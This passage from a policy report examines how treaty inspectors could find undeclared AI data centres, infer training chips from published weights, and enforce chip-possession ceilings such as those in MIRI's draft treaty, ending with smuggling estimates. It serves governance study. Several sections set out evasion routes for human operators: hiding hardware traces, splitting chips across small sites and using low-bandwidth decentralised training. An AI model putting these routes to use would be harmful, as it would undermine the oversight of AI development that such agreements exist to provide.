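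Construction gives investigators more time to find a site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes tracking a site through successive satellite images, from land clearing to finished roofs, and looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch follows take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. An operator who puts servers in an old factory with a strong grid connection can skip most of that construction. Epoch also acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that there are many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

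Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. The British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a data centre mining bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu presented the image as proof that heat reveals activity, and it does seem to. However, heat alone doesn't show whether a data centre is being used for AI or bitcoin mining, because both would give off the same heat if they drew the same power.

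Heat from an underwater data centre can be harder to detect. A current of 10 centimetres a second through a section of sea 35 metres deep and 100 metres wide carries 350 cubic metres of water a second. 150 megawatts of heat, mixed evenly into that water, would warm it by only about 0.1°C. Teague and colleagues therefore consider thermal detection unlikely outside shallow, calm water. They think the data centre's installation would be easier to spot, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it needs, and those ships normally broadcast their positions.

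Maintenance would also be difficult underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour, and many repairs have to be done by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think an evader would be more likely to choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory. Vibration sensors might detect machinery underground, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

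Electricity records cover every customer on the grid, including those whose roofs show nothing unusual. Servers that run day and night use power at a steady rate, while most offices and shops use much less at night. Many innocent sites also fit this steady pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts. A site using 100 kilowatts looks like a great many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

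An operator can stay out of utility records by generating its own electricity. A diesel generator powering 16 chips would burn roughly 160 litres of fuel a day, and a small group could get that much delivered without attracting much attention. An operator with 100,000 chips would need a power station, which it would also have to hide.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish AI training from other work at a site. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The program searches a power meter's readings for this rhythm and follows it as it drifts. The paper had no measurements from real data centres, so it used simulated ones. The method needs a meter at the site, so it would help inspectors only at sites they had already found by other means.

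Network traffic is a poor way to find a single undeclared site, because the heaviest traffic during training passes between servers inside the building. An operator can also bring in the training data on disks and disconnect the site from the internet. If the operator divides the chips among many small sites, however, those sites have to exchange results over outside connections. Internet providers might notice the large, regular transfers, though encryption would hide the content and the operator could add misleading traffic.

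*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests collecting information from firms that make the specialised parts of a data centre, because they know about purchases that satellites cannot see. An order for transformers, chillers and fibre-optic links that matches no declared site would be a reason to ask where the parts went. Hospitals and factories buy transformers and chillers too, so the combination is more informative than any one item.

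Some operators disclose what they are doing in their own documents. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes permit documents from Xinjiang and Qinghai that openly named the H100 or H200, chips restricted by American rules. In November 2026 Reuters examined more than 150 tenders, investment plans and other documents and found Chinese projects dependent on Nvidia chips worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion), according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Job adverts can also reveal which chips a company uses. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* quotes one in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sought an engineer to work with Nvidia's software, which suggests it was still using Nvidia chips to run its models.

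These companies probably saw little reason to hide, because the restrictions were American and they were writing for Chinese readers. They would presumably be more careful if their own government had signed a treaty and was secretly breaking it. Tenders and permits also describe plans, and a company may never obtain the chips it lists.

### Cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines

Police already search for hidden rooms full of equipment that uses a lot of power and gives off heat. In May 2021 they raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, England, expecting to find cannabis. They had heard that it had many visitors, seen ventilation ducts and wiring, and detected a lot of heat with a drone. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity. The signs had led police to an unusual building without showing what was in it, and servers running AI would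 have produced the same signs.

Tenaga Nasional, Malaysia's main electricity company, found illegal cryptocurrency mining at nearly 14,000 premises between 2020 and August 2025. This shows that a utility can find many small sites, but nobody knows how many Tenaga Nasional missed, so the total doesn't give a detection rate. Stealing electricity also exposed these miners. A utility can find theft by comparing the power entering a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters, but that comparison wouldn't reveal an AI group that paid for its electricity.

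Electricity records can still reveal unusual consumption at a paying customer's home. A 2006 law in British Columbia, Canada, let local governments look for cannabis by obtaining the addresses of homes that used more than 93 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, about three times the average. Electric heating and a hot tub can push a house with no cannabis over that threshold, and police forces rarely publish how many of their searches find nothing. Sixteen H100s at full load would use 588 kilowatt-hours a day, more than six times the threshold. An American house with a modern 200-amp connection could supply that much, but the bill would be far above normal for a home. If the group rented a commercial unit, the same consumption would be about average.

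The law protects homes more strongly than businesses. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at an Oregon house and detected heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and required a warrant. In British Columbia, an appeals court ruled in 2010 that inspectors needed a warrant to enter homes on the electricity list. A small group would therefore have the most legal protection if it hid its computers in a home, but its electricity use would also stand out most there.

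### How much a state could hide

Researchers have tried to estimate how much a state could hide from treaty inspectors if it used all its resources to deceive them. Koopmanschap and Barten start with production, using Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It located the buildings for only about 15% of the total, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten believe researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is the upper limit on the size of a hidden site. They expect even a site with 100,000 chips to be hard to conceal, but they can't rule one out if its operator is actively hiding it.

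The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China, by starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world had 20.2 million equal chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of them. *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. The range is a judgement about an imaginary agreement, and there has been no search for hidden data centres to test it against.

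The time a search takes matters as much as its chance of success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, but if it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months because it has more computing power. Inspectors who take six months to find the secret site would leave the leader six months to respond in the first case, but in the second the follower would already have caught up.

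In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, because deterring a cheat by then costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The general result is that inspectors have to find secret sites faster and faster if chip stocks keep growing during a pause, and this depends less on the inputs.

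Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and improvements in training across distant locations will let several small sites do the work of a large one. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. This approach seems right for new chips, but a search may be the only way to find undeclared chips that left the factory before a register existed.

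### Rewarding people who talk

A site that looks ordinary from outside still has electricians, drivers and technicians, and any of them may report it. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one reports it follows the same formula as the chance of finding a fake server in a random sample.

The alleged Super Micro scheme was expected to need about 100 people to set up dummy servers. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there was a 63% chance that somebody would. A reward that raised each person's chance to 3% would increase the overall chance to 95%. In a group of five, the same reward would raise the overall chance only from 5% to 14%. Real workers' decisions are not independent, since they fear the same employer or police. Some workers, such as a forklift driver, may not know that anything is wrong. Members of a small group may also be friends who believe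 in what they are doing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, relies heavily on this effect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who spreads a large training run across tens of thousands of sites, each too small to require registration under an agreement. MIRI argues that technicians would have to visit every site and that the evader could not keep them all quiet. Inspecting one site might also reveal its connections to others. The argument is convincing for a network of that size, but it doesn't apply to someone who needs only one site.

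*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects. It also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as a secret project to catch chip owners willing to supply one. Stings could work against a small group while it is still looking for a seller, before there is a building to find.

The United States may soon pay for information about chip smuggling. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, BIS would run a secure website for reports and give informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected as a result. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill. According to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), a credible report would have to trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. Informants would have a right to confidentiality,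 and employers could not dismiss, demote or threaten them for reporting. Federal employees could not claim a reward for information they gathered as part of their duties.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved a matching bill on 22 April. As of 24 May, the full House had not yet passed the legislation, and the president had not yet signed it.

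The rewards could be very large. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The largest possible fine for those exports would be just over $1 billion, and an informant would receive between $102 million and $306 million of it. But the government can only share what it collects, and a shell company may have no money left by the time investigators arrive. The bill also covers only export violations, so someone who reports a purely domestic system would receive nothing under it.

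Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. Rounds's office modelled the programme on one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. In its 2024 financial year, the commission paid 47 people and received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two individuals. BIS is already short of inspectors, so it would need more staff to sort reports within the 60-day deadline.

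### Reading the hardware from a model's weights

A hidden site may also leave evidence in the models it produces. The method mentioned earlier, finding hardware traces in published weights, comes from researcher Will Depue's analysis of 12 November 2026. Fakti.bg describes the method in detail.

Before training begins, a program sets a model's weights to random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called the seed. A GPU divides this calculation among its execution units, and GPUs with different numbers of units place the values differently. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on an H100 than on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Training changes most of the weights, but some original values can survive. Depue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and hardware arrangements for ones that matched the weights of published models.

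He exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of weights from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a Blackwell B300 chip, but an H100 did not produce the same result. He also reproduced starting values from another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a rented GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose processor.

An exact match of this kind can hardly be a coincidence. Suppose a row holds 1,000 numbers and each has just eight unpredictable bits. A wrong combination would match the whole row with a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. Even six trillion attempts, which is fewer than 2⁴³, would almost certainly produce no false match.

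Depue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right about all of them. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with an error rate as high as 12.5%. Developers who disclose their hardware may also use more standard software than those who don't. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site, so the method could provide new information about many models.

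Depue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. The traces in two models matched the B200 or B300, and those in the other four matched the GB200 or GB300. Earlier models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had traces of the older Hopper chips. He estimated that the five main training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips, but this figure depends on guesses about how long the runs took and how efficiently the chips worked.

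Tom's Hardware called the findings strong evidence that the companies had trained on Blackwell chips. Fakti.bg was more cautious, and said the method could become useful if others reproduced it independently. The method's main weakness is that it identifies only the hardware that generated the starting values. A developer could generate them on one rented Blackwell server and then train the model on thousands of other chips. Now that the method is public, a developer who wants to hide its hardware can also generate the values on an ordinary processor or copy the arrangement of a different GPU.

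The weights also don't show where a model was trained, because a B300 in Shenzhen would produce the same numbers from the same seed as a B300 in Singapore. A Chinese company might have smuggled the chips into China or rented them in another country, and renting them abroad was not automatically illegal. Depue's result therefore gives investigators a reason to ask these companies where they trained their models, but investigators would need shipping records, location checks or a witness to test the answer.

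## Limits on how many chips a person or firm may hold

Searching for undeclared sites makes sense only if someone has a duty to declare them. No federal law imposes that duty on Americans who buy AI chips domestically, so a resident can legally keep a thousand H100s without telling anyone. Several researchers want to change this with a possession limit, a ceiling on the computing power that a person or firm may hold without permission or monitoring. A limit would cover small domestic groups that export rules miss. It would also require officials to find and count machines in offices, university departments and homes, places that trade controls have mostly not covered.

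### What the proposals restrict

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers a treaty on training models with industrial quantities of specialised chips, but sets no numerical limit on chip holdings. States would account for their cutting-edge chips, and inspectors would look for attempts to move chips to undeclared locations, run them there, or tamper with chips at known locations. Baker offers this system as an illustration, not a policy recommendation.

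Baker bases his case for it on nuclear history. An older set of international safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, while the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure. That record is encouraging but limited, because it includes at most a few known attempts to cheat, and any successful attempts would be unknown. Baker also found that the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones, so he advises states to begin with an incomplete system whose gaps they can close later.

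In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, "But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals", proposes making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They did not calculate this number, but argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, while one set too high could end in extinction. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few private owners.

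The most detailed text is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To make these rules enforceable, the treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

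The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same task. The limit therefore applies to each cluster rather than its owner, so a company could own a million chips as long as inspectors could watch them. A second limit caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so only nine would fit within that limit.

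Several activities are exempt from the strictest rules. Owners may keep running existing models. The treaty's technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an American and Chinese slowdown, relies on registration. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog essay defending the plan, describes no limit on the number of unmonitored chips.

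| Proposal | What an owner may hold unmonitored | What happens above that |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | No number given | States declare chips and inspectors check them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | About eight H100s | Ownership is illegal without monitoring |
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents, by computing power or memory | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Plan A | No number in the essay's account | Chip factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections |

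These proposals go far beyond existing law. Ansari notes that a 2023 US executive order only required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if their network was also fast enough. That threshold is about 100,000 H100s, some 6,000 times MIRI's ceiling. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

### How long sixteen chips would take

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would manage

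16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. At this speed the job would take 3.1 billion seconds, or 99 years.

MIRI more optimistically assumes 50% efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Under those assumptions, the same run would take about 40 years. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and 7.3 days to reach 10²².

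Either way, the comfort comes from assuming that training methods stand still. Better algorithms and data reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a 99-year run becomes a one-year run after

t = ln 99 / ln r years.

A patient group would wait for better methods before starting. The table shows the earliest it could finish if it chose the best starting date and used the same method throughout the run. It also shows how low the ceiling would have to be after one year to keep the run at 99 years.

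| Yearly reduction in operations needed | Time until the run takes one year | Earliest possible finish | Ceiling needed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | 5.3 H100s |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 H100s |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | About a quarter of an H100 |

Gains in training efficiency are counted from the methods used for GPT-4, not from the signing of a treaty. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so at a threefold gain each year, the point at which sixteen chips could train an equally capable model in one year arrived in the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that outperforms the original GPT-4, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which sixteen chips could do in 20 years at the slower speed.

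The rates are uncertain. Scher and colleagues take the factor of three from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3, so the one-year point could come after 2.8 to 7.7 years. The study measured performance by how well models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do.

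The factors of six and 60 are assumptions for comparison. Six is just outside the study's interval. Sixty is less extreme than it sounds, given Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the price of running AI falls about 40-fold a year per token, the small unit of text that models process. This is weak evidence about training, because prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition, and running a model is not the same as training one. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho's team estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2.

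A fixed ceiling therefore becomes ineffective over time, and lowering it delays that only briefly. Going from MIRI's 16 chips to the book's eight halves the speed of a training run. Better methods would make up the difference in under eight months if they made training three times as efficient each year, and in two months if they made it 60 times as efficient. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the ceiling immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

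In response, MIRI's treaty would also ban research on more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training outside monitored facilities. The researchers expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually without this ban. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The ceiling therefore depends on the research ban, which is the treaty's least verifiable rule because, as they concede, a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

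The ceiling is a reasonable barrier to building a large model from scratch, but it does much less to stop people from running or modifying a model they have downloaded. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit easily in the memory of 16 H100s, but eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, so the owner would have to compress them to fit. MIRI accepts that governments can't stop people from running published models, and instead limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10²³ operations. Under MIRI's assumptions, an owner with 16 unmonitored chips would pass that limit in 73 days.

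### Gaming cards, scattered sites and old stock

The draft treaty counts any chip that an owner could set up to train or run AI, because a rule that named particular products would miss gaming cards. An RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,285 on the measure of processing performance that American export rules use, so 48 of them would exceed the treaty's ceiling of 253,184. At their launch price of $1,599 each, the 48 cards would cost about $77,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. Their slow connections would make them much worse than the H100s for training.

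MIRI says the limit would barely affect hobbyists, and that seems right for individuals. But a gaming café with 50 such cards would exceed the limit even if nobody there had ever trained a model. The memory rule may also cover some desktop computers. In 2025, Apple sold one with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared by its processor and graphics units. Three of these with the full 512 gigabytes, kept in one place, would exceed 1,280 gigabytes if shared memory counts, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

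Gaming cards matter even to proposals aimed only at data centres. Baker notes that his cost estimates hold only if commodity chips offer no loophole. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* recommends that BIS monitor where gaming cards go and refuse licence exceptions for any future card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. These measures would apply only to exports, so a domestic buyer could still acquire large numbers of the cards.

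Phones and laptops are a more distant concern. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for twice its present level, the plan would cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

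Splitting AI chips among several addresses is a more practical way around a ceiling. The draft forbids owners from breaking up an existing cluster to avoid the rule, but it allows unmonitored holdings of up to 16 chips that are not connected. Twenty holdings of that size contain 320 H100s and cost about $10 million. Working together at full efficiency, they could do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 in a year. At half efficiency, matching that would take 40 holdings.

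Sites that train a model together ordinarily have to exchange results at every step. An update for a model with ten billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit line. If each step takes ten seconds, the chips spend 94% of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the wait falls to about 3%. Average traffic is then around 0.03 gigabits a second, far below the treaty's threshold of 25. The sites would still break the rule against working on the same task, but an inspector would have to know what they were doing to detect it.

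Developers have already trained models this way. In late 2024 Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers at a time, spread over three continents. Each server held eight H100s, few enough to be legal under either ceiling. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which MIRI would require approval but 6% of the level it would ban. In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a refined method, Streaming DiLoCo, cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 without making the models noticeably worse. Their models had billions of parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

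Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised training run by 2026 at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that run used specialised AI chips. The treaty's memory limit is also meant to obstruct such runs. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of about 80 billion parameters, about an eighth the size of DeepSeek-R1. A group could divide a larger model among its sites, but the parts would have to exchange data constantly.

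Because distant sites can train a model together, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. One of their remedies is to restrict the connections out of a monitored site, which works only if somebody has already found the chips. Chips in a block of 128 could exchange data freely with each other, but the block's outside link would have enough capacity for users' questions and answers but not for training updates.

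Existing chips therefore matter as much as new ones. MIRI rejects the argument that new production will soon make old chips unimportant, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If a million existing chips are untraceable, as one estimate for hidden state projects allows, they could supply 62,500 holdings of 16. MIRI expects few unmonitored chips to remain after governments have recorded the larger clusters, but it asks governments to make only "reasonable efforts" to watch sales above one H100-equivalent and doesn't require a chip register for small holdings. A buyer could therefore accumulate chips by buying legal lots one at a time.

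### Declaring, selling and moving the chips

The draft treaty would give each government 120 days to locate every cluster above the ceiling, list its chips and bring it into a declared facility. Everyone with a covered cluster would have to report it without waiting to be asked. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction.

An American law of this kind would need an amnesty. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for having an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using a person's registration against him, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971. Owners who declare their chips before a ban takes effect wouldn't be confessing to a crime, but for those who declare later, the government would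 have to promise not to use the declaration as evidence.

MIRI suggests incentives for chip owners as well as compulsion. A government could buy their chips, or owners could keep them in a monitored facility and use them over the internet, perhaps with subsidised electricity. The government could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them in secret. MIRI rates such programmes very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, where satellites and power readings don't help.

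The price would be hard to set. An offer above the market price would encourage people to buy chips to resell to the government, and smugglers could outbid a low offer.

Officials would also need to know how many chips to expect. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms in 2019 and bought back about 56,000 of them. Nobody had registered most of these guns individually, and estimates of the number in the country ran from 56,000 to 173,000, so officials could not tell whether owners had handed in a third of them or nearly all. Chip manufacturers' sales records should give a better starting figure, at least for recent purchases through official channels.

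Moving chips into fewer buildings makes monitoring affordable. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities, and no inspectorate could keep people in tens of thousands of machine rooms. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send their chips elsewhere, and an appendix to the treaty sets out a schedule for finding them:

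| H100-equivalents in a cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding clusters above this size | Most useful domestic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite images |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, payment, stings, watching the black market |
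| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 | Reporting, payment, stings, watching the black market |

The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the treaty's main text allows 120 days for all of them. The main text also requires governments to have moved the chips within those 120 days, so giving owners 120 days to report and officials two years to find those who hadn't would not fully reconcile the two deadlines.

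The schedule also protects less than it seems to. Each deadline falls at about the time when the smallest cluster in that size band could finish a forbidden run, but a cluster just below 100 chips could finish in four months and might stay hidden for two years. Officials would have to look for the largest clusters in each band first, because those could finish soonest.

### Powers to enter and search

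MIRI leaves domestic searches to each country's law. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment would make a ceiling on chip holdings much easier to enforce in data centres than in homes. The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated trades, including car dismantling (*New York v. Burger*, 1987). Licensed data centres might also qualify, though the Court ruled that hotels do not (*City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, 2015).

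By contrast, a building inspector needs a warrant to enter a home if the occupant refuses, under *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), but can get one as part of a reasonable programme covering a whole area. A court might not extend this to a search for illegal chips, where the occupant could face prison. Police would normally need evidence pointing to the particular house.

Much of that evidence would come from other people's records. Investigators can usually obtain a seller's invoices without searching the buyer's home. Their access to electricity data is less certain. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a city's collection of household readings every 15 minutes was a search, but found it reasonable because the city wasn't looking for crime. The legal argument for using such readings to find hidden chips would be weaker. A high electricity bill also wouldn't by itself prove a violation,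 since MIRI's ceiling would allow a group to keep 16 H100s at home.

The draft treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which foreign inspectors visit suspected sites on credible information. The host country must grant access within 24 hours but need not accept more than 20 inspections a year. Each inspection requires the unanimous agreement of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. Both countries would keep using their own intelligence agencies, and a refusal would arouse suspicion.

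If a state won't comply, the draft treaty would allow others to move from sanctions to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attack. Members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would let countries act faster, but it would also make a mistake more harmful.

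### Objections from owners, researchers and civil libertarians

Astral Codex Ten responds to critics who called Plan A a global panopticon by arguing that it mostly means paperwork for chip factories and large data centres, much as American drug regulators register and inspect the makers and sellers of Xanax. The essay guesses that the rules would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of annoyance among American industries, though according to a footnote, three estimates of this shift differed widely. It also notes that banks already check their customers and that OpenAI staff already review some alarming conversations.

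The reply works better for Plan A than for a ceiling of eight or 16 chips, because a rule about factories affects a few large companies, while a rule about possession must be enforced against anyone who has chips. The essay mentions that banning cocaine led to police raids without warning and searches in the street. Enforcement could be far narrower for chips, which are much rarer than cocaine and which few people want to keep at home in quantities above 16, but police would still sometimes search the wrong house.

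Monitoring would also expose what lawful owners do with their chips. For any training run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could perform in a week, the draft treaty requires the developer to show inspectors all its code and data. Inspectors could not take copies away, and the system would record what they looked at. They would have to inspect in person until less intrusive methods are ready. Ansari cites a finding that there is no working prototype of a chip that securely meters its own computation, and an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four.

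Owners would lose control of valuable property even if they still legally owned it. MIRI suggests that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with fair compensation. The government generally has to pay when it physically takes goods, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins. It may not have to pay when a ban leaves owners to sell or export the goods themselves. In 2020, an appeals court rejected a claim for compensation over a ban on devices that make rifles fire faster.

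The treaty falls between these cases, because an owner might keep the chips but lose the right to switch them on. If inspectors could not verify how chips were being used, the chips would have to stay off. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, shutting down 16 H100s for a year would cost about $280,000, more than half their purchase price. The treaty doesn't specify who would bear that loss.

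The training rules would affect university researchers more than the limit on chips. A department with two eight-chip servers could keep them, and one with more could use its chips remotely, as many already do with rented ones. But a training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. A laboratory in Brazil would need permission from two foreign governments to try a new method, and would probably not get it, since the treaty is meant to stop new methods. Applied work in medicine or robotics would still be allowed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that something would be lost, and MIRI says that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

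In the United States, restrictions on publishing might also violate freedom of speech. MIRI points to nuclear secrets, which American law restricts even when a private person discovers them independently. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the main case, a 1979 suit against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb.

A possession limit could also concentrate control of AI, since companies with monitored data centres would keep operating while everyone else stayed under 16 chips. The draft treaty gives two governments a veto over its rules. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, and they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control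 of superintelligence. That will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the new powers.

Plan A tries to spread power more deliberately. It would stop companies from publishing the weights of new models after 2030 but require them to publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build comparable systems. It forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Even Astral Codex Ten is less confident than the plan's designers, because a government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to share research.

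## How much hardware escapes the controls

No country has tried a limit on possessing AI chips, so almost all the evidence on how many would evade one comes from American export controls on China. Investigators have traced some of the smuggled chips, but researchers estimating the total also have to guess how many remain undetected.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate covers two routes. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on, while larger operations set up real cloud companies, buy in bulk and divert some of the chips. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much each one orders, so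 the report gives each unknown a range of plausible values. The 140,000 figure is the median total from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked a random value from each range and calculated the total.

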